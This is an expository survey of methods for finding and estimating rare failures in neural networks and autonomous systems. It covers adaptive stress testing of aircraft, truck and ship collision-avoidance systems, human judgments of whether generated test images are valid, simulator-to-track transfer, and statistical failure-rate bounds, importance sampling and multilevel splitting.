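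Their method needs a probability model of the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the actions of other pilots. If p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of disturbance xₜ when the simulator is in state sₜ, the aim is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), provided that the last disturbance leads to a failure

Suppose that two sequences of three disturbances each cause a crash. The first contains one very rare event, and its disturbances have probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5. The second contains three mild disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00025 for the first sequence and 0.001 for the second, so the second is four times as likely. An engineer would normally want to fix that failure first.

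Lee and colleagues treat the search as a game in which a reinforcement learning program, one that learns from rewards, chooses the disturbances. The rewards are:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance, so that likely ones cost less
- a fixed reward if the run ends in failure
- −d if it doesn't, where d is the closest the run came to failure, for instance the smallest distance between two aircraft

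Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Before the program has found any failures, d guides its search. If the fixed reward is large enough compared with −d, the program first learns to cause a failure and then looks for more likely ways to do so.

They applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program, and the researchers could not see its internal state. They controlled the simulator through the seeds of its random number generator, since replaying the same seeds returns the simulation to the same point. Monte Carlo tree search built a tree of seed sequences and returned most often to branches with high rewards, while still exploring rarely tried branches.

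The failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none.

The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then picked the pilots' manoeuvres to cause one, so these figures are not accident rates. Lee and colleagues say that in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either no near collision was possible or the search failed to find one, so those encounters are not known to be safe.

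The individual failures were more useful than the totals. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to react, so the advice to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In another, three aircraft sent one another conflicting messages and were all told to climb, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

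Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for cases in which only one of them failed. Across 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed, starting from 10 positions. When they reversed the search, they found 39 sequences in which only TCAS failed, starting from 22 positions. This fits other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall, but it shows that replacing TCAS would introduce some new failures. One cause is that ACAS X alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary warnings.

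### A commercial truck and a simulated ship

Later work replaced the search tree with neural networks. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. Most earlier studies of this kind used simple driving programs, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck.

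In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors grow with distance, and their standard deviation along the road is 2 metres when the vehicle is 50 metres ahead. The researchers compared random simulation with adaptive stress testing and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains its generator on them and repeats.

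| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | about 95% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The 300 runs don't include training, which took another 1,000 runs for each method. Even counting those, both methods found collisions in fewer runs than the 2,000 that random simulation had used without finding any.

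Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failures, but under the noise model its collisions were hundreds of orders of magnitude less likely than those from DiFS. One possible explanation is that the program lost at least 5,000 points for every run without a collision, so the scoring strongly favoured collisions, however unlikely. In a preliminary comparison, cutting a similar penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 made the errors much more likely, but the share of runs with a collision fell from 96 to 72 per cent. The method may therefore find failures that are far from the most likely.

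Warner and colleagues also observed mode collapse, in which nearly all the collisions from adaptive stress testing followed one pattern. Hundreds of collisions may therefore reflect only a few distinct faults. DiFS found only nine collisions, but they were more varied. Four were unavoidable because the truck physically could not brake hard enough, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

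Sitorus and colleagues used a similar method on a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their program steers two other ships by choosing up to five new waypoints for each, with turns of at most 30 degrees. The best version caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. It had a memory of earlier observations, which helps when the program can't observe the simulator's full state. Two versions without memory caused collisions in 58 and 54 situations. The researchers counted these collisions in the same 100 situations they had used for training, and chance could explain the gap between 68 and 58.

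The reward in the ship study discourages sudden changes of course but encourages the other ships to head for an interception. The resulting collisions show that the avoidance system can fail when other ships steer towards its ship, which is a weaker finding than showing that an accident is likely in normal traffic.

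## Whether generated inputs are valid and predict real failures

A search for failures can return inputs that lie outside the task. For example, the property "y is at most 2.5" is true for the two-neuron network, but a search that skipped the projection step might reach (1.3, 0), where y is 2.6, and report a counterexample. This would be a false alarm, because x1 cannot exceed 1. A program needs only a few comparisons to check whether a point is inside a square, but nobody has written down a similar rule that separates pictures of handwritten digits from all other images.

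Altering an image can also change its correct label. Suppose a generator starts from a handwritten 5 and alters it until a classifier no longer answers "5". The result may be a scribble that nobody would call a digit, or it may be a clear 6, in which case the classifier is right to answer "6" and the test's assumed label is wrong. The studies below call an image valid if people recognise it as part of the task, and label-preserving if they also give it the original label. A reported failure is usable only if the image meets both conditions.

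Counting only usable failures can reverse a comparison between two generators. With shares made up for illustration:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 1,000 | 800 |
| Valid | 700 (70%) | 760 (95%) |
| Valid and label-preserving | 560 (80% of the valid) | 684 (90% of the valid) |

A reports 200 more failures than B but supplies 124 fewer usable ones.

### Five generators and 220 human assessors

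Riccio and Tonella measured these shares for five generators in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change values inside a network that generates images. DeepJanus edits curves, and the researchers found no way to apply it to photographs.

Each generator produced 100 failures for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 for house numbers (SVHN) and 20 for photographs (ImageNet). All the digits started as 5s and all the photographs as pizzas, so the results may differ for other classes. Two crowd workers looked at each image and chose its class or said that it did not belong to the task. The researchers left out images on which the two disagreed about validity. The table gives the percentage of valid images, followed by the percentage of those that kept their label:

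| Generator | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81, 92 | 77, 79 | 90, 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100, 99 | 96, 50 | 100, 95 |
| SINVAD | 100, 58 | 90, 9 | 60, 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99, 54 | 81, 46 | 100, 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100, 93 | 61, 9 | – |

Images that no longer matched their labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable ones. Of the assessor pairs that agreed, 90 per cent thought SINVAD's house numbers looked real, but most had changed into a different digit. The assessors confirmed only about 6 of SINVAD's 100 reported failures as usable, compared with about 41 for DeepXplore, even though DeepXplore had a lower share of valid images.

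DLFuzz adds only slight noise, yet just half of its valid house-number images kept their label. The original images are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so some may have been hard to read before DLFuzz altered them. Having people label the unaltered images would show how many of the label changes the generator caused.

DeepXplore has a different weakness, which is that its brightness change turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella suggest that a generator stop changing an image once it is too far from its original, because small changes can add up. Vekariya and colleagues deliberately set no such limit in their fuzzing study, because fog or blur can change an image a lot but also occur in real camera use.

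The human judgements are uncertain. The two workers disagreed on 24 to 32 per cent of the house numbers, depending on the generator, and on half of SINVAD's photographs. Leaving those images out probably makes the generators look better than they are, because an image that two people can't agree on is a poor test. Counting them as invalid would cut SINVAD's share of valid photographs from 60 to 30 per cent.

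### Automatic detectors

Human assessment is too slow for thousands of images. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers often report the average distance between original and altered images, or inspect a selection by eye. Others use a detector trained on the same images as the classifier.

An autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so one kind of detector rejects an image x when

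‖x − D(E(x))‖² > threshold

E is the encoder and D is the decoder. Riccio and Tonella tested two such detectors, SelfOracle and DAIV. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets its threshold so that it would reject a chosen share of them, here 1 in 10,000. DAIV's decoder produces a range of likely values for each pixel instead of a single value. DAIV sets its threshold to best separate the training images from a set of unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing when the task is to read digits.

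On average, the detectors agreed with the human assessors 78 per cent of the time, which the researchers describe as a good match. But the assessors accepted most of the images, so a detector that accepted every image would have scored 88 per cent on the same average.

The assessors judged 95 images invalid. DAIV caught 40 of these and SelfOracle 29, mostly among DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers. The detectors rejected nearly everything in that group, including all 46 images that people could read. Outside that group, DAIV caught 10 of the 65 invalid images and SelfOracle caught none.

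The detectors' mistakes follow from what their autoencoders learn. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so the detectors rejected most of the readable digits that DeepXplore had given a lighter background. They also accepted all 18 of DeepXplore's unreadable digits, possibly because a nearly uniform picture is easy to rebuild. On photographs, they accepted every image, including patchworks that people did not recognise as any real object. The autoencoders could rebuild the patchworks' familiar textures and edges.

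Density models take a different approach. PixelCNN++, for example, predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A detector then rejects images with a low p(x). In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola (2023) used an autoencoder and PixelCNN++ to identify invalid images produced by earlier test generators. She found that these images waste testing time and inflate coverage scores.

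A density threshold can also accept images unlike the training data. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that density models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. House numbers have smoother, simpler backgrounds, which makes their pixels easier to predict.

Neither kind of detector checks whether an input still matches its label. Both autoencoders accepted all the house-number images that SINVAD generated, though only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed a 5.

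### GANs and diffusion models

Recent test generators use networks that produce more detailed images than a simple autoencoder can. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, so it can turn pure noise into an image. Some diffusion models also take a text prompt that describes the image.

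Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, connected an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model to the same evolutionary search. For each task they made 100 starting images with each model and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. The search then altered the latent values until the classifier changed its answer. In all, 364 crowd workers judged the results, two for each image. With the larger of two step sizes, the usable failures among all those reported were:

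| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In three of the five tasks, the generator with the most reported failures did not have the most usable ones. On house numbers, the diffusion model had 12 more reported failures than the GAN but about a quarter as many usable ones. On pizzas, the diffusion model had more usable failures than the GAN despite having fewer reported ones. The counts include only images that both workers accepted as valid, so the shares are not directly comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella, who left disagreements out of the total.

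The diffusion model takes one to two seconds to make an image, while the other two models take at most about 20 milliseconds. But it can still save human effort. On CIFAR-10, a person would have to check about 14 of the GAN's failures to find a usable one, but only two or three of the diffusion model's.

A weak generator can also produce a high failure rate. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compared SINVAD with DeepHunter; DeepFault, which targets neurons linked to earlier errors; and AdvGAN, which uses a GAN to make small alterations. On ImageNet, SINVAD fooled the classifier with every image, while the others fooled it for 32 to 43 per cent of the original images. SINVAD's autoencoder could not handle large photographs, and its output included plain black images. The classifier has no "none of these" option, so it gives a black image some label, and the test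 counts that as a failure.

Newer methods try to change less of the image. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents HyNeA, which adds a small network to a diffusion model and trains this network separately for each test. The training pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer and penalises differences from the original image. Twenty raters judged that 79 per cent of the ImageNet failures it generated still matched their original label. The figure was 46 per cent for GIFTbench, an evolutionary search with a diffusion model, and 29 per cent for Mimicry, which blends two classes inside a GAN.

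HyNeA's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the raters saw only four GIFTbench images. The raters' agreement was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The developers also used HyNeA to hide road users from an object detector, but did not ask people whether the road users were still visible in those images.

Testers can also make a GAN's images more typical. Truncation moves each list of latent values w towards the average list w̄:

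w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation with ψ = 0.6 moves each value 40 per cent of the way to the average, while ψ = 1 leaves the values unchanged. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tried several values of ψ with Mimicry, and human reviewers checked 25 candidate failures at each. On handwritten digits, 11 of the 25 were valid without truncation and 20 were valid with ψ = 0.6. The average visual difference between the valid images fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

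Stronger truncation did not help further, since only 17 images were valid at ψ = 0.5. With samples this small, the best setting is uncertain. Truncation also makes rare inputs harder to find, because it pulls every image towards the middle of the training data.

### Newly collected test sets

A usable failure shows that a model is wrong about a generated image. Engineers also need to know whether the model will be wrong about new camera images, and the most direct way to find out is to collect some and test the model on them.

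In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models kept almost the same ranking, which suggests that developers had not simply tuned their models to the old test images.

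Part of the ImageNet drop came from how people checked the images. Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones by the share of crowd workers who said the label fitted. Because only a few workers rated each image, some unclear pictures scored high by chance. Logan Engstrom and colleagues estimated in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that correcting for this would reduce a drop of 11.7 points to about 3.6. Noisy validity judgements can therefore make a model seem to generalise worse than it does, even when every image is a real photograph.

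Later models lost much less accuracy on some new test sets. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, with an older network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test set | Older network (ResNet-101) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Recht and colleagues' new images | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
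| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 37.7% | 88.9% |

Unlike the older network, CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's training images, so it had less opportunity to learn patterns peculiar to that dataset. Results on the same test sets are harder to interpret for the newest models, because they are trained on even larger collections of web data, which may include the published test images.

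### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

A natural distribution shift is a change in the inputs that occurs without anyone editing them, for example when photographs come from another country or a different camera. Test generators usually imitate such shifts with filters that add blur, fog or noise.

Rohan Taori, Achal Dave and colleagues asked in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) whether models that resist the filters also perform better under natural shifts. A more accurate model tends to do better on every test set, so they estimated the score expected from a model's ordinary accuracy and measured how far the model exceeded it. If models that score 76 per cent on ImageNet usually score 64 per cent on a new test set, one of them that scores 70 per cent there has an advantage of 6 points.

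Among 204 models, those that did better on synthetic changes, such as filters, often did little or no better on natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped with natural changes. An engineer who ranked models by their resistance to filters could therefore choose one that is no better on real photographs.

Failures on filtered images predict real failures better when the filter imitates the change that actually occurs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found that methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs. A failure under a blur filter is therefore some evidence about blurred photographs, but little evidence about unfamiliar objects or unusual camera angles.

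### From the simulator to the road

Physical tests can check, for a small number of cases, whether failures in a driving simulator also happen with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Daniel Fremont and colleagues simulated a self-driving car's encounters with a pedestrian, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian. About 62 per cent of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 93 per cent of the safe ones were also safe there.

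The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to take to the track, but more than a third of its failures did not recur there. The few track runs covered only one car and one kind of encounter, so the percentages may not hold for another system.

*Mind the Gap!* compared a small physical car with a detailed digital copy of it. Although the copy was made with care, only some test results from the simulator matched those from the physical car. The researchers identified certain kinds of test for which the simulator predicted the physical results well, so an engineer might save physical tests for the rest.

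Failures found on a computer are more likely to happen in the real world if the search accounts for physical conditions. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers for a stop sign, using pictures taken from different distances and angles. When they put the stickers on a real sign and filmed it from a moving car, an image classifier gave the wrong answer they intended in 84.8 per cent of the video frames. This was a deliberate attack, tested on a classifier that saw only cropped signs, not on a complete driving system.

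### Retraining on generated failures

The gains from retraining that Vekariya and colleagues reported apply only to images from the same fuzzing process. Other experiments have tested whether such gains carry over to different kinds of input.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images with one kind of distortion and tested them on others. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but the training transferred poorly to other distortions. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to a person.

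Retraining a model on one kind of altered input can even make it less accurate on other kinds. Dong Yin and colleagues showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that training with random noise improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. Noise mainly disturbs fine detail, so the networks learned to rely more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes affect.

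A developer who retrains a car's camera network on artificial fog should therefore test it on photographs taken in real fog, as well as in rain, glare and clear weather. If accuracy rises only on artificial fog, the network has probably learned to handle the filter that produces it.

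## Estimating how often a model fails

A model's failure rate is the probability that it fails on a random input from the distribution of inputs expected in use. To estimate this rate, a tester first has to specify how often each input occurs. The number of failures a search finds doesn't show this rate, because the search favors inputs that cause failures. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, but a model can have many others whose combined probability is much higher.

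If every point in the square is an equally likely input to the two-neuron network, the property "y is at most 1.999" has a failure rate of 0.00025, or about one violation per 4,000 random points.

### The 3/n rule

If a model has failure rate p, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the two-neuron network, with p = 0.00025, this gives:

| Random tests | Chance that all of them pass |
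|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 4,000 | 37% |
| 12,000 | 5% |

An engineer who ran 1,000 tests would probably see no failures, and would need to run about 12,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

In practice the engineer knows n and wants to learn about p. If all n tests have passed, the usual approach is to find the failure rate at which this result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

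(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is 0.3 per cent after 1,000 tests and 0.025 per cent after 12,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 9.2/n with four.

The true property "y is at most 2.5" would also get a limit of 0.3 per cent after 1,000 passes. More tests lower the limit, but it never reaches zero.

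### What the confidence level means

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what "95 per cent confidence" means here. If the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 per cent. This doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit.

The difference can be large. Suppose 1,000 models take the same test. Ten of them never fail, and the other 990 have failure rates just above the limit. About 50 of those 990 will pass, along with the 10 that never fail, so about five in six of the models that pass exceed the limit.

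A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that the failure rate is below the limit. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the engineer believed about the failure rate before testing, and updates that distribution with the test results. When the tests contain few or no failures, this probability depends heavily on the prior.

Both approaches assume that the tests are independent and come from the conditions in which the model will be used. An hour of video at ten frames per second contains 36,000 images, but consecutive frames are so alike that they amount to far fewer independent tests. Both approaches also assume that the model stays the same, so if a developer repairs it after a failure, the tests it passed earlier were tests of a different model.

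The oracle can also fail during operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned action. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, that doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually with a simulation, which may be wrong.

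Salako and Muhammad also study logs that record how many errors occurred but not their type. A log might show four errors in 50,000 decisions but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a danger each time. They find that engineers who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Importance sampling

An upper limit on the failure rate may be enough to approve a model, but comparing two models requires an estimate of each one's rate. After n random tests of a model with failure rate p, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10 per cent requires 100/p tests. That is 400,000 tests for the two-neuron network and 10 billion for a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100 million.

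Importance sampling reduces the number by testing likely trouble spots more often and then correcting for the extra attention. The tester draws inputs from a second distribution, called the proposal, and gives each input a weight:

w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x under the proposal)

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failing inputs) / n

For the two-neuron network, suppose the tester draws x1 only from 0.9 to 1 and draws x2 as before. This region is one twentieth of the square, so each point in it comes up 20 times as often and has a weight of 0.05. The share of tests that fail rises from 0.00025 to 0.005. Out of 10,000 tests, about 50 should fail, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.00025. Sampling from the whole square would produce two or three failures in 10,000 tests. Reducing the error to 10 per cent now takes about 20,000 tests instead of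 400,000.

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single test would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods try to approximate the proposal. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes methods that use a surrogate, as Bayesian optimisation does, to predict where the failures are.

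### When the proposal misses a failure region

Drawing x1 from 0.9 to 1 works because every counterexample lies in that range. If a faulty version of the network also failed whenever x1 was between 0.6 and 0.602, the true failure rate would be 0.00125, but the estimate would stay at 0.00025 because the proposal excludes those points. The calculated error would also be small, because it reflects only the failures that the tester has seen.

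An estimate is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every input on which the model might fail. The tester can ensure this by drawing, say, 90 per cent of the inputs from the narrow region and 10 per cent from the whole square. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. A failure near 0.6 has a weight of 10, and the expected number of such failures in 10,000 tests is one. There is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none, in which case the tester reports about a fifth of the true rate. Each one that does turn up adds 0.001 to the estimate.

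Automatic methods can also miss a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports a test problem with two inputs and three separate failure regions. One method used a proposal distribution that put very little probability far from its centre, so it missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper's own method puts more probability in distant areas, so it is less likely to miss a region. With hundreds of inputs, there are many more places where a failure region could be.

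### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied failures too rare to show where a proposal distribution should concentrate its samples. They tested agents, programs that choose actions step by step, on two simulated tasks: driving a car around a track and keeping a humanoid body upright. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall would require more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training took.

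The researchers solved this by learning from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often during training. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew random starting conditions and ran the final agent mainly on those with a high predicted risk.

To find one failure, their method needed a median of 33 humanoid episodes, against 110,000 for random testing. Estimating the failure rate was harder, because the proposal then has to cover all the failures instead of leading to just one. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time:

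| Task | Random sampling | Learned proposal | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | about 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The method relies on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker predecessors. If it fails in a new way, the predictor may rate those situations as low-risk. The tests will then rarely include them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random sampling, and using its result if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when the new failures are too rare for random sampling to find.

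### Highway driving

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated how often a simulated self-driving car gets into danger on about 2 kilometres of Californian motorway. They trained models of human drivers on recorded traffic and put five cars controlled by these models around the car under test. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

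The researchers built their proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method, which repeats three steps: run a batch of simulations, pick out the most dangerous 1 per cent or so, and shift the distribution towards them. The resulting distribution gave more weight to simulations in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it drove 20 per cent faster. They report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as with random sampling.

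More dangerous runs did not always give a more precise estimate. For a driving program that used laser measurements, the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, was:

| Threshold | Random, 1.3 million runs | Random, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
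| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

With equal numbers of runs, importance sampling was more precise for the rarer events and slightly less precise for the most common one. But the last column leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations used to build the proposal. Random sampling with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had smaller standard errors at all four thresholds.

For a second driving program, which used camera images, building the proposal took only 20,000 runs. Even counting those runs, importance sampling had the smaller standard error at three of the four thresholds. But its estimates were lower than those from random sampling at all four, and less than half as high at one. Chance could explain this, since the four estimates use the same runs. A proposal that rarely samples some of the dangerous situations would also produce low estimates.

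O'Kelly and colleagues stress that the failure rate is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimate will be wrong, however precise it is. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha later applied the same approach to OpenPilot, a commercial driving system from Comma AI, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019).

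Many companies test less formally, by choosing difficult scenarios and counting failures. They can't convert that count into a failure rate on the road unless they weight each scenario by how often it occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of testing with driving many miles and found that neither is always better.

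### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a search score, such as the value of y. On the two-neuron network, a tester could use four thresholds:

| Event | Probability, given the event in the row above |
|---|---|
| y > 1 | 0.3125 |
| y > 1.9 | 0.082 |
| y > 1.99 | 0.098 |
| y > 1.999 | 0.0998 |

The four numbers multiply to 0.00025, the failure rate. Each is large enough to estimate from a modest number of samples:

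1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and count those with y above 1. About 312 should qualify.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the square or brings y down to 1 or less. This spreads the copies over the region where y is above 1.
4. Count how many of the 1,000 now have y above 1.9, and repeat with the next threshold.

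If the steps spread the copies perfectly, the result has a typical error of about 18 per cent. The same 4,000 samples drawn at random would contain one failure on average, with a typical error of 100 per cent. This comparison understates the computation splitting needs, because every small step also requires a run of the network. With ten steps per copy, the total is about 31,000 runs, and random sampling with that many would have an error of 36 per cent. Splitting's advantage grows quickly for rarer failures, because making a failure ten times rarer adds about one more round to splitting, while random sampling needs ten times as many samples for the same accuracy.

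Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied the method to neural networks. They set the thresholds automatically so that the top 10 per cent of inputs survive each round. If the property is true, no input reaches the failure threshold and the rounds would continue forever. The program therefore stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and reports a failure rate of zero.

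One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network were false and the other 328 were true. Splitting found a counterexample to each false property and estimated a failure rate of zero for each true one. Random sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed eight of the false ones and took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took three seconds.

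On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and matched random sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. No such comparison is possible for the rarest failures, but the estimates stabilized as the researchers increased the number of steps, which is an indirect check.

A reported zero does not prove that the network never fails. Webb and colleagues point out that counterexamples may occupy a part of the input space smaller than the chosen minimum, or have no volume at all. An attacker could still use them. The method can also overlook failures surrounded by low-scoring inputs. If these failures formed a thin strip, few or no samples might land in it during the first round, and later rounds would move towards higher scores elsewhere.

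Importance sampling and splitting suit different problems. Splitting requires a graded score, which Uesato and colleagues did not have because their agents either failed or didn't. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because a good proposal distribution is hard to find when there are many inputs.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems must almost never fail. In the early 1990s, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considered an aviation requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish such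 a rate.

They then examined two proposed shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as developers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug would take longer to appear than the one before, and the final one alone would take about 340,000 years.

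The second shortcut is to write several versions of the program and use the majority's answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs, shared failures were far more common than independence would predict.

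Butler and Finelli add that a successful test of independence would prove little. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A team that tested for 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no shared failure. If the team then assumed independence, it would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a self-driving fleet must travel to show that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

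### Replies to the argument

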